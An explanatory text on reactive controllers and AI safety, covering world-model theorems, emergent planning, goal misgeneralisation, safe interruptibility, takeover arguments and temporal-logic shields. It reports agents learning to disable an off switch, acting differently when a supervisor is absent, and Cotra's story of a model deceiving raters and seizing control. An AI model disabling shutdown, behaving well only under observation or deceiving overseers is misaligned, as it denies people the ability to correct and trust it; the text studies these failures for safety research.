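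The formal setup assumes that the environment has finitely many states, that an agent can get from any state to any other, and that the probability of an action leading from one state to another never changes. The agent has at least two possible actions, observes the whole state and never acts at random. It receives a goal made up of one or more sequences of subgoals joined by "or", written in temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events. For example, a maintenance robot might have to repair a machine step by step, or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth of a goal, n, is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence.

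The agent also has a failure rate, δ, which measures how far it falls short of the best possible agent. If the best possible agent would achieve a goal 80 per cent of the time, an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 must achieve it at least 72 per cent of the time. The theorem does not depend on how the agent was trained or how it works internally.

The proof works by giving the agent a choice between two incompatible goals and observing which it pursues. Suppose a delivery robot has to push a stiff door, which opens with probability P on each push. An investigator wants to learn P by watching only the robot's first move. The robot can press either a blue or a red button before pushing the door ten times. If it presses blue, it succeeds if the door opens at most six times, and if it presses red, it succeeds if the door opens more than six times. It can't influence how often the door opens, so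 only its choice of button matters.

If P is 0.7, the door opens more than six times with probability 0.65, so a competent robot presses red. When the investigator raises the limit from six to seven, the robot switches to blue, because the door opens at most seven times with probability 0.62. The investigator can infer from this switch that the door opens about seven times in ten. The robot doesn't have to be perfect. A failure rate of 0.1 allows it to pick the less likely option only when the two probabilities are close, and neither 0.35 against 0.65 nor 0.38 against 0.62 is close enough.

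More pushes allow a more precise estimate, and the investigator can repeat the procedure for every action and pair of states. Richens and colleagues prove that the error in the estimate, P̂, satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

With P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and n = 51, the error bound is √(0.5/45), or about 0.105. At n = 5001 it is about 0.0105, so making the goals roughly a hundred times as deep reduces the bound by a factor of ten. An agent that often fails can also have an accurate model. With δ = 0.9, an agent may achieve only a tenth of the best possible success rate, but at n = 451 its bound is also about 0.105.

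The model may leave out rare events. If an event's probability P is 0.001, with n = 51 and δ = 0.1, the bound on the model's error is about 0.0067, nearly seven times P. The agent could therefore treat a one-in-a-thousand accident as impossible and still satisfy the theorem. This is a serious gap for an overseer, who may care most about rare accidents.

Richens and colleagues also prove that a myopic agent, whose goals all concern the result of its next action, needs no world model. Even if the agent always makes the best choice, its choices place no useful limit on any transition probability. If it turns left rather than right to reach a certain place, left must be at least as likely to work, but the chances could be 90 and 80 per cent or 2 and 1 per cent. The goals with ten pushes avoid this problem because they make the robot compare the door's behaviour with a number the investigator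 chose.

They tested the method on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. Agents with more training experience could handle deeper goals. At every depth tested, the agents failed completely on some goals, so the theorem's guarantee didn't apply to these agents. The average error in the recovered model nevertheless fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, as the theorem's bound does. The method can therefore work on agents that don't meet its assumptions, at least in a small environment.

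*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act at random or observe only part of the state. For agents that act at random, the theorem requires a failure rate below one half. Without this limit, it would cover a robot that chose its button at the stiff door by tossing a coin. That robot would succeed half the time whatever the value of P, which is always at least half as often as the best possible robot, so it could have a failure rate of one half while knowing nothing about the door.

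Randomness also makes the recovered model less precise. At a depth of 101, with P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, Cifuentes's bound is about 0.12, compared with 0.075 for an agent that never acts at random. Cifuentes also recovers a model using simpler goals, which join only two sequences with "or". The goal "at most six openings in ten" joins hundreds, because the openings can come in any order.

### What the world-model theorem leaves open

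The theorem applies to agents that people can give many goals. The office robot has one fixed behaviour and no input for a goal, so an investigator can't offer it a choice of buttons. A robot that follows spoken instructions comes closer, but the theorem covers it only if it does reasonably well on long goals as well as short commands. Richens and colleagues conclude that no model-free shortcut leads to general agents, and contrast this with Brooks's view that the world is its own best model. Their conclusion follows for agents that can handle many kinds of long goals, but it does not rule out a machine with many narrow skills that each work without a model.

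The theorem also shows only that a policy encodes a model. Richens and colleagues say explicitly that it doesn't show whether the agent uses the model to plan. A planner could work out which button to press for every possible limit on the number of openings, write the answers in a table, and then be deleted. An investigator could recover P from the table, although the robot that reads it only looks up answers. A universal plan for many goals would similarly encode the knowledge of the planner that produced it. Zhu observes that the term "world model" is ambiguous enough to cover even what a policy implicitly contains.

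The recovered model describes the real environment, which may differ from what the agent represents. An agent might know a great deal but plan so badly that its choices reveal little of it. Richens and colleagues suggest that examining the agent's internals could then uncover knowledge their method misses. But their method needs no access to those internals, so an overseer could use it on a system whose developer keeps them private.

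Coping with a changed environment requires even more knowledge than pursuing many goals in an unchanging one. Suppose the lamp in the office is always on when the dock has power and off when it doesn't. An agent could predict both perfectly without knowing whether the lamp depends on the dock's power supply or the dock depends on the lamp's. But the agent would need to know this to predict whether the dock would still have power if someone unplugged the lamp. Richens and colleagues cite an earlier proof, by Richens and Everitt, that an agent able to adapt to enough changes of this kind must have learned a causal model.

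### Reactive rules that run on predicted inputs

A robot can also make plans with the same rules that it uses to react. Brooks's robots can't anticipate the effect of an action before they sense it, which can make them slow to react or lead them into dead ends. To address this, Chalfant (1993), in *Planning in Subsumption Architectures*, gives each behaviour module a predictor that estimates what the robot's sensors would read after the module acted.

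These predictions go into a "virtual" copy of the sensor readings. The modules and their predictors respond to the virtual readings much as they would to real ones, which produces another prediction. Each repetition extends the plan further into the future, although prediction errors accumulate. The robot scores alternative plans for quality and starts on the best one. Distant parts of a plan remain vague until the robot is about to carry them out, so abandoning a plan wastes little work.

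The office robot's light-steering rule could have a predictor of where driving towards the brightest light would lead. If the predictor had the positions of the dock and the window, it would predict that the robot would reach the window with a flat battery, and the robot could choose another course. A predictor that was wrong about the light would mislead the robot, as a wrong description of an action misleads Maes's network.

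Chalfant's robot is a borderline case because it plans, but its reactive modules still produce all its behaviour. It forms possible courses of action and compares their predicted results, yet it has no central planner, and its knowledge of cause and effect is spread across the predictors. Without the feedback loop, the same modules would make an ordinary subsumption robot. An overseer who examined only the rules for each behaviour could therefore miss the planning, but recording the virtual readings could show the outcomes the robot predicted.

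### A network that learned to plan

Engineers built prediction into Chalfant's robot. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for planning in a network that nobody had designed to plan. The network plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an 8×8 grid. The player can't pull boxes, so a wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

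The network uses a design called DRC, which Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. It has three layers and runs three rounds of internal computation before each move. It also carries memory from one move to the next, so it isn't reactive in the strict sense. Bush and colleagues trained it by model-free reinforcement learning on 250 million moves. At Sokoban, networks of this kind outperform MuZero, which plans with an explicit model, and they improve further with extra computing time. This behaviour suggests planning, but a large set of learned rules of thumb might also produce it.

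Bush and colleagues set three conditions for planning. The agent must form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and let them influence its actions. The agent doesn't need a separate world model as long as it predicts consequences in some way.

They used linear probes to look for plans. A linear probe is a simple classifier that tests whether a network's internal activity contains particular information in an easily readable form. For each square of the board, each layer of the network stores 32 numbers, written together as a vector g. The probe learns a vector of weights wₖ for each possible answer k, and calculates a score:

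lₖ = wₖ · g

For each possible answer, the probe multiplies each of the 32 numbers by its weight and adds up the results. It predicts the answer with the highest total. One set of probes predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto a square, and another predicted the direction in which it would next push a box off that square. The possible answers were up, down, left, right and never. Bush and colleagues could find the correct answers only by letting the agent finish the puzzle.

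A probe might work out the answer from information about the board, even if the network had not. Bush and colleagues guarded against this by using very small probes, with 160 weights each, and by training other probes on the board alone for comparison. They trained the probes on 3,000 games and tested them on 1,000. The agent never steps onto many of the squares, or pushes a box off them, so a probe could be right most of the time by always answering "never". The researchers therefore scored the probes with macro F1, which weights each possible answer equally. If "never" was correct for 90 per cent of squares, a probe that always gave that answer would be 90 per cent accurate, but its macro F1 score would be only 0.19 out of 1.

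The probes that read the network's activity did far better than those that read the board. Including the eight surrounding squares hardly improved the scores of the network probes, but considerably improved those of the board probes. This suggests that the network stores its intended moves for each square at the matching place in its memory.

When Bush and colleagues drew the predictions as arrows on the board, the arrows usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. Some paths grew forward from a box, others backward from a target, and several could develop at once. In one example, the network began with an attractive route that turned out to be blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. This is evidence that the network evaluates its plans, though a few selected examples are weaker support than the probe results.

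A probe can find information that a network never uses, so Bush and colleagues also intervened on the network's activations. Adding a multiple of the probe's weight vector for "left" to the activations for a square raises the probe's score for "left" there. If the agent then pushes a box left when it would otherwise have pushed it up, the change has affected its choice. Bush and colleagues could use these interventions to make the agent form and carry out plans they had chosen. The method is similar to swapping a stored goal, but it changes the agent's intended steps. The plans also emerged during training at the same time as the agent's ability to benefit from extra computing time.

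Mohammad Taufeeque and colleagues traced part of the mechanism in a similar network in 2025. They found groups of numbers, with each group representing pushes of a box in one direction. A high value at a square marks a planned push there. Learned connections between these groups extend a path one square at a time, forward from boxes and backward from targets. The connections encode how each push changes a box's position, so they contain part of a world model. Where a path runs into an obstacle, negative values spread back along it and erase its last few steps, which lets another path develop. Model-free training therefore produced both predictions of what actions do and a procedure that uses them.

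In earlier work, Taufeeque and colleagues found that their network sometimes paced in circles on difficult levels, which gave it more rounds of computation before it committed to a push. An observer who saw only its moves could easily mistake the pacing for aimlessness, and a behavioural measure that penalises wasted moves could score the network low just when it was planning most.

Sokoban may be unusually favourable to this kind of planning because the whole board is visible, each action's effect is certain, and the network's memory has the same layout as the board. A robot in an office has none of these advantages. But a network doesn't need memory to look ahead. In 2024 Erik Jenner and colleagues studied the policy network of the chess program Leela Chess Zero without the program's usual search through future moves. The network maps a position to a move in a single pass. In positions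 with one clearly best line of play, a simple probe of its internal activity predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92 per cent accuracy. Interfering with the activity at the square where a future move would land also had an unusually large effect on the network's choice of current move.

Leela's network learned from games in which the program did search ahead, so it may have absorbed some of the results of that search. Still, the network represented future moves despite having no memory. An overseer therefore can't rule out planning in a large network just because it has no memory or was trained with a model-free method.

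## Whether a system without a stored goal can pursue an unintended one

A controller can competently pursue the wrong outcome without planning, as the office robot does when it drives to the window. A robot with a different fault could make its owners just as unhappy, but it would need a different repair.

The robot at the window shows goal misgeneralisation. Its team rewarded docking with a low battery, as intended, and it drives as capably as before, but towards an outcome that coincided with docking only while the blind was down. Specification gaming is different because the team rewards the wrong thing. If the team gave the network a point for every docking, whatever the battery level, it could learn to roll off the dock and straight back on all day, scoring very well but sampling hardly any air. The team would need to fix the reward. If instead dust covered the light sensors and the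 robot turned in circles until its battery was flat, that would be incompetence, and cleaning the sensors would fix it.

A tacit goal is enough for goal misgeneralisation. Shah and colleagues define this failure as one in which a learned system, placed in a new setting, still has the capabilities that the intended task needs but does some other task well instead. Their definition does not require the system to represent a goal internally or to want anything. They count a system as capable of a task if a little tuning would make it do the task well. If a short round of training with the blind up would teach the network to tell the lamp from the window, perhaps by brightness, the robot has misgeneralised its goal. If its sensors cannot register any difference, it lacks a capability, and more training will not help without a better sensor.

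### A coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Their main example is CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for getting the coin. They used model-free reinforcement learning to train networks on 100,000 generated levels, always with the coin at the right-hand end. The networks were strictly reactive controllers because they had no memory and saw only the current frame.

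When the researchers placed the coin at random, the agents generally ignored it and went to the end of the level. They still got past the obstacles, so they had kept their skill. Placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem, and doing so in a larger share reduced it further.

An agent that only runs to the right will sometimes hit the coin by accident, so a trained agent's success rate should be compared with a baseline. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, found that a standard agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of 50,000 test levels, while a crude program that switched at random between three ways of moving right got it in 55.50 per cent. They scored the game differently from Langosco and colleagues, so the two sets of results are not comparable. They think the agent's small advantage may come from avoiding monsters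 and lava. In one level, it jumped against the end wall indefinitely with the coin in view behind it. When Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with an agent that had a memory, it scored almost the same with an invisible coin as with a visible one, so the failure is not limited to networks without memory.

Armstrong and colleagues also tried to fix the problem with their company's proprietary method. An agent explored 50 of the changed levels without any reward, and the method then produced two candidate goals that could explain the original reward: reaching the coin or reaching the right-hand end. A person looked at two pictures to choose between them. After further training on the chosen goal, the agent got the coin in 71.70 per cent of levels. An agent that pursued the average of the two goals, without human input, got it in 65.42 per cent. This resembles Stuart Armstrong's earlier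 proposal for a robot that detects when its reward is ambiguous, but here the training program compares the candidate goals, so the final controller need not store them.

An agent's own success can also put it in situations it wasn't trained for. In another game, Shah and colleagues rewarded an agent for collecting apples and penalised it when monsters caught it. Shields gave protection but no reward. They trained one agent on runs of 25 steps, during which monsters were almost always present, and tested it on runs of 200. After destroying the monsters, it kept capably collecting shields it no longer needed, and collected fewer apples as a result. An agent trained on runs of 100 steps did not do this. A short test would have missed the fault, because the unfamiliar situation arose only after the agent had done well for a while.

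### How many revealing cases training needs

The 2 per cent that worked in CoinRun is not a general rule. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) describes networks trained to guide a mouse through mazes. In one game the cheese was usually in the top left corner, so "go to the corner" and "go to the cheese" nearly always required the same moves.

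Abdel Sadek and colleagues' theory explains why a few exceptions in training may not be enough. Suppose the best possible score in a maze is 1, and the cheese is away from the corner in 1 per cent of the training mazes. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 points per maze on average, so training that stops once the average score is within 0.01 of the best possible may produce that mouse. But in a maze where the cheese is elsewhere, the same mouse can lose the whole point. The researchers therefore favour training on the mazes where the policy has the most regret, meaning its score falls furthest short of the best possible. They prove that if a policy's worst expected regret is at most ε, its expected score is within ε of the best for every mixture of mazes of the same general kind.

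In the experiments, ordinary training on randomly drawn mazes led to misgeneralisation in two of three games until about 10 per cent of the mazes separated the two goals. In the third game, 1 per cent was enough. In the game with cheese in the corner, every regret-based method tested succeeded when 1 per cent of the mazes separated the goals. The strongest version, which calculated the best possible score exactly, succeeded at every nonzero share tested, down to one maze in 100,000. Outside a toy game, a training program usually has to estimate that score. In a game with keys and chests, one regret-based method that relied on estimates did worse than ordinary training.

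These methods can find a revealing case only if the simulator can produce it. If the simulated office has no window, and the program that varies the office cannot add one, the robot will never lose a point for driving towards daylight. The methods also need a reward that remains correct in unusual cases. Both conditions require the designers to have thought about windows, at least in general terms.

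### What a learner takes from being stopped

An owner who sees the robot heading for the window would want to stop it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* warns that a sufficiently capable agent may resist or circumvent shutdown to preserve its goals. A controller without a stored goal has none to preserve, but if it is still learning, each interruption changes the experience it learns from.

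*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors for a reward of 0.6 or fetch boxes from outside for a reward of 1. It rains on half of the trips outside, and a person then has to shut the robot down and carry it in, so it earns nothing. Fetching boxes therefore earns at most 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay indoors, even though the person only meant to keep it dry.

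Whether a learner picks up this kind of bias depends on how it updates its values. Q-learning and a similar method called Sarsa both store a number Q(s, a) for each action a in each situation s. After each step they move that number part of the way towards a target:

Q-learning: r + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)

Sarsa: r + γ · Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action that the learner actually takes next

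Here r is the reward, s′ is the next situation, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Q-learning uses the value of the best next action, even if the learner takes a different one. Sarsa uses the value of the action the learner takes next, including one that an operator forces on it.

Orseau and Armstrong's proof uses an example with two places, called A and B here, and a discount factor of γ = ½. In A, the learner can stay and earn 0.9 or cross to B and earn 1. In B, the good action also earns 1, but an interruption forces an action that earns 0. Without interruptions, the best policy earns 1 at every step, which is worth 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2. Staying in A forever is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8.

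Suppose both learners have found the best policy when an operator starts to interrupt half of the visits to B. The good action in B has a value of 2, and the forced action has a value of 0 + ½ × 2 = 1. Q-learning's target for crossing remains 1 + ½ × 2 = 2, whatever the operator does. Sarsa's target is 2 on an uninterrupted visit and 1 + ½ × 1 = 1.5 on an interrupted one, an average of 1.75. Its value for staying is 0.9 + ½ × 2 = 1.9, so it comes to prefer staying. That value later settles at 1.8, which is still higher than the value of crossing, so Sarsa keeps avoiding B, the only place where the operator interrupts it. Sarsa does this without a model of the operator or a prediction about being stopped, only because its value for crossing is lower.

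Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning's values converge to the same numbers with or without interruptions, and that plain Sarsa's may not. They fix Sarsa by computing its update target with an action drawn from the learner's own policy instead of the forced action. The proofs assume a finite environment in which the learner can reach any state from any other and keeps trying every action. Interruptions must also leave the learner some chance to continue, although that chance can shrink towards zero over time. The result covers only the values that learning converges to, so a Q-learner could still behave oddly before then. Deleting the interrupted episodes from the training data is unsafe because it can introduce its own bias.

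*Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extends the idea to several learners at once. It describes off-policy methods, such as Q-learning, as good candidates for safe interruption. These methods can learn about one policy while following another. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether methods that search directly for a good policy can be fixed as easily. None of this affects a controller that is not learning. For example, the office robot's hand-written rules stay the same however often a colleague picks it up.

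### An off switch and an absent supervisor

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) tested small networks in simple grids of at most ten by ten squares. In one, the way to the goal passes through a square where the agent has a 50 per cent chance of freezing until the run ends. A button on a longer route turns the freezing off. The agent gains 50 points at the goal and loses 1 for each step.

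*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which reuses this world, gives the lengths of the two routes. The direct route takes 8 steps and earns 42 if the agent gets through, while the detour to the button takes 12 and earns 38. An agent that freezes keeps losing points until the 100-step limit, so the direct route averages (42 − 100) / 2 = −29. Training on this reward therefore strongly favours pressing the button, although the designers wanted the agent to leave it alone.

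Leike and colleagues trained two model-free algorithms for a million steps each. A2C, which learns from the policy it is following, as Sarsa does, learned to press the button. Rainbow, a descendant of Q-learning, ignored the interruptions, as Orseau and Armstrong's theory predicts. For this to work, Rainbow had to learn from the move actually taken, so the researchers changed their code to record "up" when an interruption replaced the agent's chosen move, "left". If the code had recorded "left", the network would have learned that moving left often fails where interruptions occur.

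In another world, the agent can take a short route to the goal across a square where it loses 30 points if a supervisor is present. The supervisor is present in half of the runs, and the network's input shows which ones. Without a supervisor, the short route earns 47 points and the long route earns 41. The designers wanted the agent to take the long route every time, but both algorithms learned to take the short one whenever the supervisor was absent. A lookup table could do the same with one set of entries for each case, so a controller can behave well only under observation without planning to deceive anyone, but only if its input reveals whether it is being observed. An overseer can check for such inputs and compare the controller's behavior in runs with and without signs that someone is watching.

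In both worlds the reward favoured the unwanted behaviour, so these are specification failures rather than goal misgeneralisation. Leike and colleagues expected these failures because neither algorithm has any mechanism for avoiding them. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) applies the same tests to agents built on language models, which are far more capable than these small networks.

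### Whether resistance needs foresight

One view is that a system can resist correction only if it can predict that someone will switch it off, recognise that this would prevent some outcome, and choose an action that keeps it running. The blue-minimising robot can do none of this. If this view is right, a reactive controller may do damage but will not resist people who try to stop it.

The opposing view is that training can produce behavior that would otherwise require planning. A network trained with A2C had no memory and no built-in model of its environment, yet it learned to disable its off switch. Pressing the button that disabled the switch had led to more reward, so training made that action more likely.

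A defender of the foresight view can reply that this habit covers only one button in one place. A planner could work out how to get round an unfamiliar switch, whereas A2C's network would have no response to it. Leike and colleagues did not test a moved button, but they did train both algorithms to cross a lake of lava by a bridge and then shift the bridge by one square. The agents ran straight into the lava or bumped into the same wall for the whole run, and averaged −72.5 and −78.5 points. Networks this brittle are unlikely to defeat an unfamiliar switch.

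The opposing view seems right about switches that a controller encounters in training, but the foresight view seems right about new ones, at least for networks that have not learned to plan as the Sokoban network did.

A controller can also be hard to stop because of a rule written for another purpose. The office robot turns away from anything close, including a hand reaching for its off switch, so a colleague who tries to catch it on the way to the window may have to corner it first. The Singapore Consensus recommends shutdown mechanisms that work outside the agent's reasoning and cannot be tampered with by the agent. For the office robot, a remote switch that cuts power to the motors would work, because obstacle avoidance doesn't affect the switch.

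### Reward and what a trained system pursues

Some accounts of how an AI system might come to resist people assume that training on reward produces a system whose goal is reward. *Two Tales of AI Takeover*, a sceptical essay, retells one by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. A company trains a model called Alex by rewarding outputs that human raters like. The raters have predictable biases, so deceiving them sometimes earns Alex more reward. Alex understands its training well enough to exploit this, and learns to value reward. Once deployed, it takes control to secure its reward.

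Alex Turner argues that trained agents do not seek reward, which challenges the middle part of this account. Two experiments on goal misgeneralisation support his argument, at least for fairly simple agents.

Shah and colleagues studied an agent that had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. They then replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent's input included its latest reward, so it had evidence of every mistake. It kept following the partner as its losses grew, and did far worse than an agent moving at random. An agent that sought reward and could use that evidence would have stopped following.

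The other experiment comes from CoinRun, where Langosco and colleagues trained an agent with a reward for coins. Their method had two parts, an actor that chooses the moves and a critic that estimates future reward and helps train the actor. The critic gave its highest estimates near the wall at the end of the level, and a coin's presence made no discernible difference to them. The researchers then let the character pass through the wall. If the actor had been pursuing the states the critic rated highest, it would have stopped there or come back, but it kept moving right all 114 times.

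Unlike Alex in Cotra's story, neither agent understood that it was in training, so these results can't show what a much more capable model would come to value.

*Two Tales of AI Takeover* mainly raises doubts about planning. It expects future AI systems to have goals in a modest sense. For example, if a rat has learned to walk three steps to a lever, and walks six when someone moves the lever further away, it helps to describe the rat as heading for the lever. Cotra's story assumes more than this, as does Evan Hubinger's story of a model that behaves well in training only to serve a hidden long-term goal. Both assume that training will by default produce preferences about outcomes that hold in every context and reach beyond the current training episode, along with policies that plan to bring about whatever those preferences rank highest. The paper finds the arguments for these assumptions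 unconvincing. Someone who agrees has less reason to fear a takeover, but should be just as willing to check the blind, because CoinRun's agents and the office robot did not need such preferences to go to the wrong place.

### Shah and Wei Dai on designs without goals

If long-term goals are the main danger, designers could try to build capable systems without them. Rohin Shah makes this case in *AI safety without goal-directed behavior*, which builds on his argument that an intelligent system can be coherent without having goals. He still thinks superintelligent systems would probably be goal-directed by default, because goal-directed systems are economically efficient, and he wants researchers to look for alternatives that are also efficient.

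Shah suggests a system that follows instructions in ordinary language and interprets them with common sense. It would not stop its user from giving a new instruction, because it would infer that the user would not want that. He also suggests a collection of limited services, such as one that writes plans and one that carries out the next hour's work. If a system maximises a utility function, a small error in the function could be disastrous, so Shah hopes for systems that have no such function and are safe because of the way they reason. He doesn't claim to know how to build them, only that nobody knows enough to rule them out.

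These systems would be much more capable than a reactive controller, and one of them includes a planner, so Shah's argument does not apply to the office robot. Goal misgeneralisation also weakens the argument somewhat, because a system that learned common sense from examples could apply it wrongly in a new setting, even without a utility function.

Wei Dai replied that he was about equally pessimistic about designs with and without goals. Researchers already have a body of theory about goal-directed agents, which might one day let them reason rigorously about safety, but they would have to develop a theory of the alternatives from scratch. Shah thought an informal solution would very likely be good enough, and that there was no time for a formal one. Wei Dai added that theory also makes informal thinking less confused. Shah strongly agreed, and called losing this benefit the biggest downside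 of trying to build systems without goals. The problem is smaller for simple controllers, since Orseau and Armstrong could prove their theorem about Q-learning without assigning it a goal.

Wei Dai next argued that goal-directed agents are efficient by default, whereas the alternatives have to be both efficient and safe, and that competitive pressure may turn these alternatives into something close to goal-directed agents anyway. Shah answered that a system with some chance of causing a catastrophe is less efficient than it seems, and he hoped that people could convince the relevant developers of this. He still considered Wei Dai's point significant. The history of robotics supports Wei Dai's argument, because engineers added planners to reactive robots when they wanted them to take on new tasks.

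Wei Dai also argued that most alternatives to goal-directed AI keep people in the loop, and that people can be manipulated, coordinate badly and may let their values drift. Shah objected that a goal also has to come from people. Wei Dai suggested that it could come from an idealised version of them, and that a system already pursuing that goal would continue to do so even if real people became corrupted. Shah accepted that this could work but was unsure whether a system without a goal could do anything similar.

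### Disputes about words and disputes about fact

People who agree on everything the office robot does can still disagree about whether it has the wrong goal. Shah and colleagues require only that a learned system capably does the wrong task. Langosco and colleagues also require that its behaviour looks more like an agent's than a device's, on a measure devised by Orseau, McGill and Legg. Langosco and colleagues tested this measure on paths they had scripted in a small grid. A path that led straight to the goal's old position had a 99.99 per cent chance of coming from an agent, while one that wandered at random until it met a memorised route had a chance of about 7 per cent. The office robot could well count as a device, since a short rule about light predicts its trips. Its battery would still go flat, but under the stricter definition it would not have misgeneralised a goal.

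The question of whether A2C "resisted" its off switch is also about words, because nobody disputes that it pressed the button. It is a question of fact whether training tends to produce long-term planning and whether designs without goals can compete. Researchers could begin to settle the dispute over foresight by training memoryless networks with many kinds of off switch, then giving them a new kind and recording how often they disable it. They would also have to examine the networks for planning, since a network that disabled the new switch might have learned to look ahead.

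## Specifying the behaviour of a reactive controller

"AI Safety Gridworlds" (Leike et al., 2017) describes an off-switch environment in which the designers wanted the agent to leave a button alone, but the reward favoured pressing it. The designers could instead have written the rule "never step on the button" and checked every move against it. A rule like this suits a reactive controller because it constrains what the machine does and doesn't require the machine to have an internal goal.

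### Safety and liveness

Computer scientists describe a machine's behaviour as a trace, a possibly infinite record of what it sensed and did at each step. A property is a set of allowed traces. In 1977 Leslie Lamport distinguished two kinds of property.

A safety property requires that something bad never happens, such as the robot hitting someone. If a trace violates it, the violation occurs at a definite moment and nothing later can undo it. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, such as the robot docking after its battery runs low. No finite trace can violate a liveness property, because the good thing may still happen. Even if the office robot has stopped with a dead battery, a colleague might carry it to the dock tomorrow.

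Every property combines a safety property and a liveness property, and the two need different kinds of proof. Engineers prove safety by finding a condition that holds at the start, still holds after every step and rules out the bad event. They prove liveness by finding a quantity that keeps falling but can't fall forever, such as the number of moves remaining to reach the dock.

An owner usually needs both safety and liveness properties. An air-sampling robot that never leaves its dock will never hit anyone, but it won't do its job. Adding a deadline turns a liveness property into a safety property, since "docks within ten minutes of a low reading" can fail at a definite moment. The deadline version is often harder to prove, but it is closer to what the owner wants.

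### Three formulas for the office robot

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a notation for such properties. It adds a few operators to ordinary logic: G means "at every step from now on", F means "now or at some later step", X means "at the next step", and p U q means that q eventually happens and p holds until then. Three formulas for the office robot are:

1. G(close → ¬forward). Whenever something is close, the robot does not drive forward.
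2. G(low → F docked). Whenever the battery is low, the robot eventually docks.
3. G(docked → (docked U full)). Once docked, the robot stays there until its battery is full, and the battery does eventually fill.

The first is a safety property, the second is a liveness property, and the third combines the two. The robot's rules guarantee the first in any room, as long as the obstacle sensors work. The second holds only while the lamp is the brightest light. The third depends on the catch on the dock and on the electricity supply, neither of which is part of the controller.

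### Building a controller from a formula

Reactive synthesis produces a controller directly from a formula. *The 4th Reactive Synthesis Competition (SYNTCOMP 2017)* (2017) traces the problem back more than fifty years, but the annual contest between synthesis tools began only in 2014 and added a track for full LTL in 2016.

To synthesise a controller for the office robot, the team would first separate the inputs, which the environment determines, from the outputs, which are the motor commands. They would then describe how the robot moves and write a formula in which assumptions imply guarantees:

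G(lamp brightest ∧ path clear) → G(low → F docked)

The synthesis tool treats the formula as a game. In each round the environment picks an input and the controller responds with an output. The controller wins if the resulting trace satisfies the formula. The tool finds all the states from which the controller can win whatever the environment does, and stores a winning output for each one. If the starting state is not among them, no controller can satisfy the formula under those assumptions, so the team learns before building anything that it needs a better sensor or a stronger assumption.

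*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the advantage of this method with a car heading for a cliff. The car has to brake long before the edge, when nothing has yet gone wrong. A synthesis tool works this out in advance, so the finished controller only has to look up its response, much as a situated automaton acts on goals that its compiler has already processed.

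The formula above is an implication, so it is true whenever its assumptions are false. If someone breaks an assumption by raising the blind, the formula is satisfied whatever the robot does, and a correctly synthesised controller could drive in circles. Engineers also find it hard to describe a physical environment both faithfully and precisely, and synthesis becomes too difficult to compute when the dynamics are complex.

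### Shielding

Alshiekh and colleagues use the same method to synthesise only a shield, a component that blocks unsafe actions, and leave most of the behaviour to a learned policy. Synthesising the shield requires a safety property and a rough description of the environment, but not knowledge of how the policy works.

In an invented example, a robot works in an office that is a three-by-three grid, with its charging dock in one corner. At each step the robot moves to a neighbouring square or waits, and both actions use one unit of charge. The dock restores the full six units. The rule is that the charge must never reach zero except on the dock. Away from the dock, the robot can be on any of eight squares with any of six charge levels, from zero to five, which makes 48 states.

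The algorithm first marks the eight states with zero charge as lost. In each later round, it also marks every state in which all the available actions lead to a lost state. With one unit left, a robot next to the dock can still reach it, but a robot on any of the six squares further away cannot, so the algorithm marks six more states. The next round marks three states, in which the robot has two units left and is three or four moves from the dock. The round after that marks one state, in which the robot has three units left and is four moves away. No more states are marked after that, and in the 30 that remain, the robot has at least as many units as it needs to reach the dock.

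The shield blocks any action that leads from one of these 30 states to a lost one. For example, a robot with three units left and three moves from the dock may only head back. If it went one square further, it would still have two units and would not break the rule immediately, but it would be four moves from the dock. The shield also keeps the robot out of the opposite corner permanently, since the round trip takes eight units, so that corner goes unsampled even though nobody asked for this.

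The shield's restrictions depend on what the environment is allowed to do. If a person may block the robot for one step on each trip, the robot needs one unit of charge in reserve, so the shield also closes the two squares that are three moves away. If a person may block it indefinitely, no amount of charge is enough, and the shield keeps the robot on its dock. One way to avoid such extreme caution is to accept a small, stated risk. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) belongs to a line of work on shields with guarantees of this kind.

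Alshiekh and colleagues give a larger example, a 100-litre water tank. Up to two litres a second flow in while the valve is open, and up to one litre a second flows out. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds. With one step per second, the half of the valve rule that covers opening is G((closed ∧ X open) → (XX open ∧ XXX open)). The resulting game has 602 states. The shield prevents the valve from opening above 93 litres, because at 94 litres three seconds of inflow could fill the tank.

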